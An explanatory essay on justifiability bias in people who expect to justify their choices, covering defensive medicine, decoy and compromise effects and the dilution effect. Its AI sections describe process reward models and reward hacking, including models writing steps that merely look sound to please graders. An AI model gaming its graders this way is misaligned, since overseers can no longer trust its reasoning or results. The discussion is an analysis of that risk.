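# Justifiability bias under accountability, and AI reasoning shaped to please its graders

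## What it means to justify a choice, and how an AI model's reasoning is graded

Justifiability bias is the tendency to favour an option or consideration more than its merits warrant because it is easy to defend. Psychologists look for it in people who expect to explain their decisions to someone else, such as a boss, a court or a committee. A related worry applies to AI models. Developers train some of them by scoring the reasoning they write out, and reasoning that merely looks right may score highly.

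In July 1999 Daniel Merenstein, a third-year resident in family medicine, examined a 53-year-old man and discussed the risks and benefits of prostate cancer screening with him, as nearly all national guidelines advised. He never saw the man again. Another doctor later ordered a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test without any such discussion, and the man turned out to have incurable cancer. The man sued. According to Merenstein (2004), in *Winners and Losers*, four physicians testified that they simply test men over 50 without discussing it, and the patient's lawyer argued that Merenstein should have done the same. In June 2003 the jury cleared Merenstein but found his residency programme liable for $1 million.

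During the year before the trial, he came to see his patients as possible plaintiffs. He stopped discussing the risks and benefits of screening, ordered more laboratory and radiological tests, and referred more people elsewhere. He thought this was worse medicine, but he did it anyway because a doctor is harder to blame after ordering a test.

Merenstein's account is one man's recollection, and the figures from the practice that the patient sued are mixed. Researchers were already studying screening conversations there at the time. HealthDay's *Lawsuit Does Not Change Physican Approach to Patients* reports that 91 percent of patients said they had a say in the decision before the lawsuit, 87 percent during it and 90 percent after. The researchers concluded that their data on shared decisions did not support the idea of defensive medicine. But physicians became more likely to say that they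 had made the final decision themselves (3.3 percent before, 11.1 percent after), and PSA testing rose by 6 percent while national rates stayed flat. So the lawsuit may have changed the doctors' behavior a little, and Merenstein's probably changed more than his colleagues'.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component, meaning that they had passed over the best option for the organisation to protect themselves. This number is rough because it comes from self-reports by people who chose to answer. One manager was "pretty confident" that an external applicant would do a job better but hired the internal applicant because superiors were pressing for it. A manager who makes a defensive decision in this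 sense knowingly chooses a worse option for the organisation. Justifiability bias is broader, because the need to justify a choice may also change which option a person believes is better.

Psychologists have evidence that having to justify a choice can push people toward the option that is easiest to defend, and also that it can make them think more carefully. One question is how strong the first effect is and when the second occurs instead. Another is whether grading an AI model's reasoning step by step similarly selects for steps that look defensible over steps that are sound. The comparison with people is an inference that only evidence about models can test, because training changes a model through a different mechanism from the one that affects a person awaiting an interview.

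### Who answers to whom, and for what

Accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain and justify one's views or choices to another person or group, called the audience. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers ask "Who must answer to whom for what", and they include the rules for judging the answer and the consequences of a poor one.

How people respond to having to justify a choice depends largely on whether they can guess the audience's opinions in advance. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) presents a theory built on this difference. The theory assumes that people prefer to use little mental effort. When the audience's views are known, people can save effort by adopting them, a shortcut that Tetlock and colleagues call the acceptability heuristic. For example, someone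 who must explain a budget to a director famous for hating debt can propose one without debt. When the audience's views are unknown, people have no position to copy, so they have a reason to imagine objections from several sides and test their own view against them, a process known as pre-emptive self-criticism. Tetlock and colleagues also raised the possibility that people might just retreat to the middle of the scale. Once people have committed themselves to a position, the theory predicts that they will put most of their effort into defending it, whoever the audience is.

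Under outcome accountability, people answer for how a decision turned out, and under process accountability, for how they made it. A government analyst who must judge whether a foreign country is building a nuclear weapon works under pure outcome accountability if her superiors check only whether her judgment was correct. She works under process accountability if they ask whether she described the quality of her sources, stated her uncertainty and considered alternative explanations. Those three requirements come from a list of standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007, which Tetlock and Mellers read as leaning heavily toward process. The list also includes accuracy, with the caveat that it is sometimes hard to establish.

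Most organisations mix process and outcome accountability, as Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. People commonly complain that pure outcome accountability rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky, and that pure process accountability can become an empty ritual, with employees excusing bad results by saying they followed best practice.

Process accountability also varies in how much it prescribes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a range. At one end, a rulebook specifies every step of the job, as on an assembly line. At the other, people hear only that someone will judge the quality of their reasons, and they know almost nothing about that person's preferences. Laboratory experiments are mostly of the second kind. Their findings may not carry over to an office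 with a detailed rulebook, because people can learn from the rulebook what their audience wants.

### Sound reasoning and defensible reasoning

Reasoning is sound when its steps are correct and support the conclusion, regardless of who reads it. How easy it is to defend, however, depends on the audience. Merenstein's conversation with his patient was easy to defend to the people who wrote the national guidelines, but much harder to defend to a Virginia jury that had just heard four doctors say they never have such conversations.

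A good reason for choosing an option is usually also a good way to justify it to others, so an audience that asks for reasons will mostly favour good choices. Problems arise only when an audience accepts unsound reasoning because it is fluent, familiar or customary, or rejects sound reasoning because it is unusual or hard to follow. Patil and colleagues describe how an organisation can build this mismatch into its routines. Where everyone agrees on what a proper procedure looks like, an employee can satisfy superiors by following it, even if the procedure is defective.

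A preference for defensible options shows bias only when something makes an option easier to defend without making it better. The standard example is the decoy effect, in which more people choose one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other.

Sound reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct result, because chance can make a careful analyst wrong or a careless one right. Someone who checks only results will sometimes reward bad reasoning because the result happened to be right, regardless of how persuasive the reasoning was.

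### How scores shape what a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Developers first set these by training the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting them to make the words that actually came next more probable.

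A model can answer a hard question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought. The chain of thought affects the answer because each new word depends on the text before it, but that does not mean it accurately records how the model reached the answer.

Developers then often train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a person, a simple program that checks answers, a reward model (a model trained to produce scores) or another language model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the word choices in high-scoring solutions more probable and those in low-scoring solutions less probable.

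Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by route A half the time and by route B the other half, and the grader scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.5. The average score is 0.7. Route A is above the average and route B is below it, so training makes A a little more frequent and B a little less frequent. After many rounds, the model takes route A nearly every time.

This adjustment depends only on the score. If route A earned 0.9, the model's parameters move in the same direction whether it earned that score by being correct or by being neatly laid out. The model also doesn't need to anticipate the grader in the way that Merenstein anticipated a courtroom. A style of reasoning that scores well becomes common whether or not anything in the model represents the grader's existence.

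Under outcome supervision, developers train the model only on judgements of its final answer or result. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the answer with the known solution; for computer code, it runs tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checks need problems with known answers or clear specifications, and that a single mark at the end of a long solution gives little help in finding the step that went wrong. Under step-level supervision, also called process supervision, developers train the model on judgements of its individual reasoning steps. Researchers disagree about whether the extra guidance is worth the risk of training the model to please whoever judges the steps.

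### Scoring a solution step by step

Having people mark every step of millions of solutions would be very expensive, so developers train a second model to do it. This is a process reward model. It scores step $i$ from the question $q$ and all the steps up to and including that one:

$$r_i = \mathrm{PRM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that express a step's expected contribution to the final answer from labels that express whether the step is correct in itself. The choice of label affects how a solution's overall score is calculated from its step scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two openly available process reward models for mathematics. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, so the overall score is that of the last step, $R = r_n$. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates the first error, so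 the overall score is the lowest score of any step, $R = \min_i r_i$.

A made-up example shows how much the totals can differ. A jar holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and a model is asked what share are red, as a decimal. It writes the three steps below. The scores assume that each kind of grader does its job well.

| Step | Is the step sound? | Score as chance of success | Score as correctness of the step |
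|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The share is 16/64. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2. Cancel the 6 above and below the line, which leaves 1/4. | No | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3. As a decimal, 1/4 is 0.25. | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| **Total for the solution** | | **0.97** (last step) | **0.05** (lowest step) |

The answer, 0.25, is right, but step 2 is invalid. A fraction can be simplified by cancelling a factor that the top and bottom share, but not by crossing out matching digits. With 13 red marbles out of 39, crossing out the 3s gives 1/9, when the true share is 1/3.

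Outcome supervision gives the marble solution full marks. The grader that estimates the chance of success correctly gives it nearly full marks, because a solution that has reached 1/4 is very likely to end in the right answer. Only the grader that judges each step on its own catches the error. The rule for the total also has to fit what the scores mean. If a developer used the last score in the right-hand column instead of the lowest, the total would be 0.90 and would not reflect the error. In the case of 13 out of 39, by contrast, all these methods would mark the solution down if the graders worked properly, because the bad step leads to a wrong answer.

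The 0.05 in the table also depends on the grader recognizing that step 2 is invalid, even though it looks a lot like a legitimate operation. A correct solution might say "cancel the 6" if both numbers were multiples of six. A grader that judged the step by its appearance might give it 0.90, and training would then make crossing out digits more common. A grader can also make the opposite error. If it gives a correct but unfamiliar step 0.05, the lowest-score rule gives the whole solution a low score, however good the rest of it is.

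In accountability terms, the grader is the audience, step-level supervision resembles process accountability, and outcome supervision resembles outcome accountability. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because the model can learn the grader's preferences without being told what they are. Many rounds of scoring adjust the model's parameters toward those preferences, so the grader resembles a known audience more than an unknown one.

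Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. Tiwari and colleagues describe it as exploiting accidental correlations between the score and the goal. The term doesn't imply an intention to cheat. A model that simplifies fractions by crossing out digits, and is trained only on fractions where this happens to work, is hacking an outcome score. A model that fills its working with steps that merely look careful would be hacking a step score, and this second kind of hacking might connect justifiability bias to AI training.

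People do something similar when they are judged on results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services they had not yet received, at a cost to the company as a whole.

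## The case that people choose what is easiest to defend

The Heinz managers presumably knew that shifting shipments did the company no good, but some psychologists argue that people who are honestly trying to choose well also choose what they can most easily defend. The best-known version of this idea is in *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993), which proposed that when a choice is hard, people look for reasons for and against each option and pick the one with the most convincing reasons, so that they can justify it to themselves and to others.

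Economists usually assume a simpler model, in which each option has a certain value to a person, who chooses the one with the highest value. Shafir and colleagues don't reject this model, but they doubt that people have a full set of values ready to consult. Someone comparing two flats may not know how much extra commuting a lower rent is worth until they have to decide. Even a careful comparison may end in a near tie, which a reason then settles. Shafir and colleagues use "reason" to mean any factor or motive that affects the decision, whether or not the person could put it into words.

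Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, points out that the theory adds nothing when a reason only reflects an option's value. The theory makes distinct predictions only when a reason appears or disappears while the value stays the same. Shafir and colleagues collected experiments in which this seems to happen.

In one experiment, the psychologist Paul Slovic showed people two gift packages of cash and coupons, with one amount missing, and asked them to fill in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive. A week later they had to choose between the two, and 88 percent took the package that was better on whichever part, cash or coupons, they considered more important. That choice is easy to explain, and by their own estimate they gave up nothing by making it. But the amounts they filled in may have understated how much they valued the more important part, in which case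 they were choosing what they preferred.

Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine passing a shop on the day of a one-day sale. When the only CD player on offer was a popular Sony for $99, 66 percent of students said they would buy it and 34 percent said they would wait and learn more. When the shop also had a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, the share who would wait rose to 46 percent. The Sony was as good a buy as before, but a student who bought it now had to explain why she hadn't bought the Aiwa. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, only 24 percent would wait and 73 percent would buy the Sony. (The rise from 66 to 73 percent could easily be chance, since only 62 students saw that version. The difference in waiting is more solid.)

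People can also turn an option down because it comes with a bad reason to choose it. In a study of cake mixes, an optional offer to buy a collector's plate, which most people didn't want, cut one brand's share from 31 to 14 percent. In a related study, people thought choosing brands with worthless bonuses was harder to justify and more open to criticism.

The argument is stronger when someone else will judge the choice. People usually know less about other people's tastes than about their own. A shopper who says "I care more about quality than price" may be talking to someone who cares about price, but nobody will dispute that one beer is cheaper than another and just as good. So when people don't know their audience's views, we would expect them to favor options backed by arguments that are hard to dispute, even when those arguments have little to do with which option suits them. Kivetz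 (1999), in *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice*, describes consumers as sometimes "choosing the most defensible reason rather than the best option". He proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people who feel a need to justify their spending may buy too few luxuries, because a living room sofa is easier to defend than an extravagant water-bed.

Shafir and colleagues admit that the theory is vague. Almost anything can count as a reason after the fact, and asking people for their reasons doesn't help much, because people are sometimes wrong about why they made a choice. The theory should therefore be judged by how well it predicts choices in advance.

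### Awarding and denying custody

Shafir (1993) made one such prediction in *Choosing versus rejecting*. He asked 170 people to imagine serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of a child after a messy divorce. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, lots of work-related travel and minor health problems. Half decided which parent should get custody, and the other half decided which parent should be denied it.

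With only two parents, awarding custody to one means denying it to the other. Since 64 percent of jurors awarded custody to Parent B, about 36 percent of a similar group should have denied it to Parent B when asked which parent to deny, but 55 percent did. Shafir's explanation, which psychologists call compatibility, is that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. Parent B has more of both, while Parent A gives a juror little reason to award or deny custody.

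Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success.

| Version of the problem | Awarded custody to Parent B | Denied custody to Parent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 1993 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Original wording, 2021 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| New descriptions of both parents, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Original Parent B, revised Parent A, 2024 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two gave results similar to Shafir's, two showed the opposite effect, and four, including the custody problem, showed no effect. Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, had already tested the custody problem in 2018 and found a small effect opposite to Shafir's, as quoted in *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's list of replication attempts.

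Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions no longer meant what they had in 1993. They asked people to rate each attribute from −5 to 5 and found that Parent A had become rather attractive. A reasonable rapport with the child scored 2.4 and a relatively stable social life scored 2.6, though both had been roughly neutral thirty years earlier. They then wrote two new versions in which Parent A was closer to neutral again. In both versions, Parent B was the majority choice when jurors were asked which parent should be awarded custody and also when they were asked which should be denied it. Shafir and Cheek acknowledged that they had tried the original wording in 2021 and failed to get the old result.

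Both new versions had more than 500 participants and a plan registered in advance, so the pattern is probably real for those descriptions. But the researchers had to select the descriptions carefully to produce it, so it is hard to say how often people outside a laboratory face a choice balanced in the right way.

It is also unclear how much the experiment has to do with justification. The jurors answered to nobody, and they may have just paid attention to whatever the question mentioned. A rival explanation, the psychologist Douglas Wedell's accentuation account, gives justification a larger role. Wedell argued that people feel more need to justify choosing something than rejecting it, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. A mixed option like Parent B should then do better under the "choose" question only if people think it is the better option overall, and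 do worse if they think it is the worse one. In the 2021 replication, 9 percent voted for a political candidate with both strong and weak points, and 71 percent picked the same candidate when asked whom not to vote for. The total of 80 percent fits accentuation and is the opposite of what compatibility predicts.

Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for accentuation when they compared people's choices with their ratings of how good each option was. Ganzach (2025) also argues for it in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*. Neither the 1993 result nor its failure to replicate is therefore evidence against the idea that people choose what they can justify. But the replication measured how good the options seemed to people, not how much they felt they had to justify themselves, so it supports that idea only indirectly.

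### Decoys and compromises

Decoys offer a cleaner test, because a decoy adds a reason to choose an option without changing the option itself. In an experiment by Simonson, students saw a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another for $2.80 with a rating of 75, so neither was better on both price and quality.

Suppose the choice also includes a $3.10 beer rated 75, which lies directly to the left of the $2.80 beer on the chart. It is a decoy for the $2.80 beer, which has the same rating and costs less. The $1.90 beer doesn't clearly beat the decoy, because its rating is lower. In the same way, a $2.20 beer rated 65 is a decoy for the $1.90 beer. In general, a decoy lies in the part of the chart where one of the original options is clearly better than it and the other isn't.

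A decoy shouldn't attract anyone to the option that beats it. Suppose every student places some fixed value on each beer. A student who picks the $2.80 beer out of three must value it more than the $1.90 beer, so she would also have picked it out of two. The $2.80 beer can't have more takers when there are three beers than when there are two. Choice theorists call this rule regularity. If A and B are the original options and C is the new one, then

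$$P(B \mid \{A, B, C\}) \le P(B \mid \{A, B\})$$

Simonson's students broke the rule that adding an option should not increase the share of people who choose an existing one. When only two beers were on offer, 31 percent chose the $1.90 one, and adding its decoy raised that to 43 percent. Adding a decoy for the $2.80 beer instead raised its share from 69 to 77 percent.

The proof assumes that the new option doesn't teach people anything about the old ones, but sometimes it might. Shafir and colleagues mention that the retailer Williams-Sonoma once sold a bread-baking machine for $279 and then added a somewhat larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger machine, but sales of the $279 one almost doubled. Shoppers could reasonably have taken the $429 price as a sign that $279 was a fair price for a bread machine. That explanation fits less well when the choice is between $6 in cash and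 an elegant Cross pen. With only those two options, 36 percent of people took the pen. When the experimenters added a plainly less attractive pen, 2 percent took that one and 46 percent took the Cross pen. This increase is weak evidence by itself because it falls just short of statistical significance. Researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether the decoy effect occurs in real purchases, and Simonson did not try to settle that.

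He did predict a new effect. He described four televisions to students by price and picture quality: $146 and 65, $299 and 80, $350 and 85, $503 and 100. They lie on a straight line, because each extra point of quality costs $10.20. Suppose each shopper has a favourite spot on this line and likes a television less the further it is from that spot. If a shop that sells the $299 and $350 televisions adds the $146 one, it should draw customers away from the $299 television, which is closest to it. Anyone who preferred the $350 television should still prefer it.

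Simonson found that the $299 television instead gained at the expense of the $350 one, because it had become the middle option. Its share was 48 percent when it was in the middle and 23 percent when it wasn't. Adding the $503 television at the other end did the same for the $350 one. This compromise effect doesn't always break the regularity rule, because the new option also takes customers of its own. To get around that, Simonson described an extra option in some problems and told students that it was not available. Half the students chose an apartment six miles away when they compared it with one other apartment. That share rose to 66 percent when students also read about an unavailable apartment that was closer but in worse condition.

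Across five kinds of product, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was the middle option, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. This compromise effect is stronger evidence for reason-based choice than the decoy effect, because Simonson predicted it from the theory before testing for it, whereas researchers already knew about the decoy effect when he explained it.

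### Choosing in front of the class

Simonson's main question was whether having to justify a choice makes these effects stronger. He expected it would, because a decoy gives people an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, and a middle option is never very far from what an unknown audience wants.

He began with a pilot study of 147 students on a marketing course. He told some that the class would evaluate their choices individually and might ask for justifications, and promised the others complete confidentiality. Both groups showed the compromise effect, but it was significantly stronger among students who expected an evaluation ($t = 2.19$). The decoy effect was also significantly stronger in that group ($t = 2.46$).

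Study 1 was larger, with 372 students at three universities in the southeastern United States. They rated how important each attribute was to them, then made choices in 12 sets. Simonson told the confidential group not to write their names on the questionnaire. He told the other group that a booklet would list their choices alphabetically by last name, that the class would evaluate their decisions, and that they might have to justify them. These students printed their names on the questionnaire and initialled each page of choices. In every group, some students saw only the two original beers or cars, and the rest also saw a decoy for one or the other. The table gives the share of students who chose each option.

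| Option | Who sees the choice | No decoy | Decoy for this option | Decoy for its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer, quality 65 | Nobody | 36% | 42% | 26% |
| | The class | 27% | 44% | 11% |
| $2.80 beer, quality 75 | Nobody | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| | The class | 73% | 87% | 53% |
| Car, 24 miles per gallon, ride quality 83 | Nobody | 33% | 59% | 29% |
| | The class | 44% | 65% | 17% |
| Car, 33 miles per gallon, ride quality 73 | Nobody | 67% | 69% | 31% |
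| | The class | 56% | 83% | 34% |

When students expected the class to judge them, 87 percent chose the $2.80 beer if the decoy favoured it and 53 percent if the decoy favoured the $1.90 beer. In the confidential group, the same switch only moved its share from 57 to 67 percent. On average over the four options, switching the decoy moved choices by about 17 percentage points more when the class would see them.

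The other columns show the audience's effect more clearly. When choices were confidential, three of the four options gained only 2 to 6 points from their own decoy, compared with the sets that had no decoy, and the fourth gained 26. When the class would see the choices, the gains were 14 to 27 points. So most of the clear violations of regularity came from students who expected to explain themselves. Each percentage comes from about 60 students, though, so any single figure could be off by several points.

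Students who chose neither of the two original options in the table picked the decoy, a clearly worse option. When choices were confidential, 10 percent did so in one of the car sets and 7 percent in one of the beer sets. When the class would see the choices, no decoy got more than about 3 percent. Expecting to explain themselves seems to have made the students less likely to choose the decoy, though it made them more likely to be swayed by its presence.

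The $1.90 beer is an exception. With its decoy, it got about the same share in both groups, 42 percent in private and 44 percent in front of the class. Simonson thinks many students expected their classmates to approve of the better beer. The first column fits this, because the $2.80 beer did better in front of the class even without a decoy. People can usually guess something about an audience's views, and they use those guesses when they choose.

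To combine the results, Simonson fitted a logit model, which gives each option a score $V$ and turns the scores into probabilities of choice:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}, \qquad V = 0.82\,U + 1.17\,\mathrm{DOM} + 0.44\,\mathrm{HDOM}$$

$U$ is the option's estimated value to the student, which Simonson worked out from the importance ratings the student gave before choosing. DOM is 1 if the option beats a decoy and 0 if it doesn't. HDOM is 1 only if the option beats a decoy and the student expects the class to judge the choice. The standard errors of the three coefficients are 0.18, 0.13 and 0.19.

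The model implies that if two options are worth the same to a student, the one that beats a decoy is about 3.2 times as likely to be chosen as the other in private ($e^{1.17}$) and 5 times as likely in front of the class ($e^{1.61}$). The justification term, 0.44, is statistically significant but imprecise. It is a little more than twice its standard error, so the true figure could be close to zero or close to 0.8. The estimate may be even less certain, because the model treats each student's beer and car choices as if they came from different people.

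For the compromise effect, the corresponding model is

$$V = 1.40\,U + 0.63\,\mathrm{COMP} + 0.05\,\mathrm{HCOMP}$$

with standard errors of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.11. COMP marks the middle option, and HCOMP marks a middle option that the student expects to defend. The compromise effect itself is strong, but the justification term is tiny and could easily be zero. So the pilot found that an audience strengthens the compromise effect and the larger study didn't.

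Simonson suggests that the audience in Study 1 wasn't threatening enough. On a scale from 0 to 10, students in the accountable group rated their chance of having to justify their choices at only 4.2, against 2.2 in the confidential group, and the difference was smaller at two of the three universities. The justification term was significant at Simonson's own university, where the instructions worked better. His explanation could be right, but he looked at that subgroup after seeing the overall result, which makes it weaker evidence. The results also don't show that an audience strengthens only the decoy effect. The gap between 0.44 and 0.05 is less than two standard errors, so the two terms may not differ.

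In Study 2, Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a marketing class would react to each choice. They thought the class would be less likely to criticise an option that beat a decoy, and that such an option would be easier to justify. They also expected less criticism of middle options, but didn't think these would be easier to justify. Sixty-five of the students said they would sooner criticise someone who tends to avoid middle options than someone who tends to pick them, though some described people who pick the middle as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity". If middle options draw less criticism but are no easier to justify, it would make sense that an audience strengthens the compromise effect less reliably than the decoy effect.

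In Study 3, Simonson had 21 graduate students think aloud while they chose. One student chose between three supermarkets. Store A was the closest but had the least variety, store C was further away but had the most, and store B had fewer items than C and was half a mile further away. The student had earlier rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety only 4, and first chose A. Then the student noticed that C was better than B on both counts and said "I will change my decision and choose C".

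In 41 of the 82 decisions that involved a decoy, a student chose the option that beat it without first declaring one attribute more important than the other. Only 39 percent of these choices matched the importance ratings that the student had given beforehand, compared with more than 80 percent of the rest. Students used more words than in the typical decision for 69 percent of these choices, and were more likely to mention that the decision was difficult. They seem to have relied on the decoy when they had compared the options and still couldn't decide, which doesn't fit the idea that people use a decoy as a shortcut to avoid thinking. However, the sample is small and nobody in Study 3 faced an audience.

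Simonson's results bear on the theory by Tetlock and colleagues that an audience with unknown views makes people criticise their own position in advance. His students mostly had to guess what their classmates liked, and those who expected an evaluation spent longer on the questionnaire, 25.7 minutes against 23.0, so they may well have thought harder. But they were also more open to a consideration that had no bearing on which car or beer would suit them, and Simonson concluded that more complex thinking does not necessarily lead to better decisions. He couldn't show that anyone ended up worse off, because the students never drank the beer and no one can say whether a given student should have preferred the cheaper one.

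### What good reasons earned investment clubs

*Good Reasons Sell* (Barber, Heath and Odean, 2003) compared individual investors with investment clubs, whose members pool their money and have to agree on what to buy. Both tended to buy shares that came with an easily stated reason, such as the company's place on a list of most-admired companies. The clubs did this more than the individuals, but such reasons did not improve their returns.

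This supports the idea that having to persuade other people makes a presentable reason more attractive. But it isn't an experiment. Investors choose whether to join a club, and those who join may already like famous companies. The result on returns also has an innocent explanation. Anyone can read a list of admired companies, so share prices probably already reflect it. A good reason of this sort would then be no help in picking shares, but it would do little harm apart from the cost of the trades it encouraged.

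### Reasoning as a way to convince others

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber fit findings like these into a broader theory of why people reason. They argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments that others produce. This would explain why people are so bad at looking for evidence against their own opinions, which is odd if reasoning exists, as most people assume, to help individuals reach true beliefs and good decisions.

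They start from the fact that people depend heavily on what others tell them, and that others are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. Listeners need a way to check claims they won't accept on trust, and speakers need a way to convince them. Someone trying to persuade has little use for arguments against her own side, so we should expect a bias toward supporting evidence. We should also expect people to prefer decisions that are easy to justify. On this view, Simonson's students were using reasoning for its normal purpose when they chose the car they could defend.

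The theory allows that people can reason well. Mercier and Sperber think people are much better at judging other people's arguments than at finding flaws in their own, and they point out that groups who discuss a logic problem often do far better than individuals who work on it alone. A speaker facing critical listeners has to find arguments that survive criticism, and true conclusions tend to have more of those.

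The main reply, made by the psychologist Jonathan Evans in a commentary published alongside the article, is that reasoning is for thinking and not just for arguing. People also use it to imagine the consequences of an action and to solve new problems. A hunter who works out where an animal will be tomorrow, for example, gains from being right whether or not anyone needs convincing. If reasoning also developed for purposes like this, a preference for defensible options may be a habit people pick up from having to explain themselves, rather than a basic feature of how they reason.

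Mercier and Sperber can accept that people sometimes reason well alone, because their claim is about the main function of reasoning, not its only use. This makes the dispute hard to settle with experiments on choice, since both sides would expect Simonson's students to lean toward the option that was easier to defend in front of the class and would disagree only about why.

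## The dilution effect and the weight given to irrelevant facts

Simonson's students leaned toward options they could defend. An audience can also distort judgements that involve no choice between options, by leading people to use irrelevant facts. The best-known example is the dilution effect, in which people make less extreme predictions when they are given irrelevant facts along with relevant ones.

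Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect in 1981. People in their experiments predicted a student's grade point average. Those who knew only that he studied 3 hours a week expected poor grades, and those who knew only that he studied 31 hours expected good ones. But people who also learned facts such as how many plants he kept made predictions closer to the average, sometimes much closer. A separate group had already rated such facts as useless for predicting grades.

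It's hard to say what someone should predict from 31 hours of study, so it's also hard to say how large the mistake is. One of the earliest demonstrations of dilution, an experiment by the psychologist James Shanteau, used beads instead, which makes the right answer easy to calculate. Box A held 70 percent white beads and 30 percent red, and Box B the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each one back, and people estimated the probability that it was Box A. If the two boxes were equally likely to start with, then after $w$ white and $r$ red beads the odds in favour of Box A are

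$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{w-r}$$

Drawing two white beads makes it 84 percent likely that they came from Box A. Each additional pair of one white and one red bead cancels out, so the estimate should stay at 84 percent. People's average estimate started too low, at 69.3 percent after two white beads, and then moved further from the correct answer, to 64.0 percent after one such pair and 60.6 percent after two.

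*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (2015) notes that results like these suggest that people average the evidence when they should add it up. Two white beads are 100 percent white, four beads with one red are 75 percent white, and six with two reds are 67 percent white. Someone who goes by the average will become less sure of Box A with each added pair of one red and one white bead.

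Nisbett and his colleagues explained the student predictions by similarity. They thought that people predict an outcome by asking how much a person resembles it. In a simplified form, the resemblance is

$$S = aC - bU$$

where $C$ is the number of features that the person shares with the typical case, $U$ is the number of features that don't belong to it, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. Studying 3 hours a week is a feature of the typical student with bad grades. Keeping plants and playing tennis aren't, so each one makes the lazy student look a little less like a typical failure, even to someone who knows that tennis has no effect on grades. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for instance, four such details would cut the resemblance from 1 to 0.2.

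This explanation implies that it matters which irrelevant facts people read. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded that Nisbett and his colleagues found dilution because their irrelevant details happened to make the student less typical of the category. Details that are typical of the category can leave a prediction unchanged or even strengthen it. Still, irrelevant facts have usually diluted predictions in experiments that followed the original design.

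### Expecting a taped interview

By the late 1980s, Tetlock and others had found that accountability reduced several biases, such as overconfidence and clinging to first impressions. They thought it worked by making people consider more of the evidence in more complex ways. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, argued that this way of thinking should make judgments worse when most of the evidence is irrelevant, and tested this with the dilution effect.

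In the study, 160 undergraduates read descriptions of two people. They predicted the GPA of Robert, a student, and rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. Each description had one version that suggested a high answer and one that suggested a low one. Robert studied either 31 hours a week or 3. David either had violent sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a local school to promote good race relations.

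Some students read only these facts. Others also read irrelevant ones, for example that Robert played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, or that David had an IQ of 110 and liked to tell jokes. A third group read more relevant facts that agreed with the first ones, for example that the hard-working Robert found most of his courses extremely interesting. The last group read relevant facts that suggested the opposite.

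Tetlock and Boettger checked carefully that their irrelevant facts were irrelevant. They had 45 students rate about a hundred items, and kept an item as irrelevant only if at least 80 percent judged it to be of no value for the prediction. Fifteen more students confirmed that the items were still uninformative when read together. But if people think that tennis players tend to have average grades, then learning that Robert plays tennis is a good reason to predict an average grade. So another 40 students were also allowed to label each item as a sign of an average person, and more than 80 percent still called the chosen items irrelevant. These students were willing to use the "average" label, since more than half of them applied it to 15 of the 50 items they saw.

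Before reading anything, half the students learned that the researchers would interview them afterwards about the types of information people use to form impressions of others. They signed a form allowing the researchers to tape the interview. The other half learned that their answers were confidential and that even the experimenter wouldn't know how they had responded. Nobody told the accountable students what the interviewer thought.

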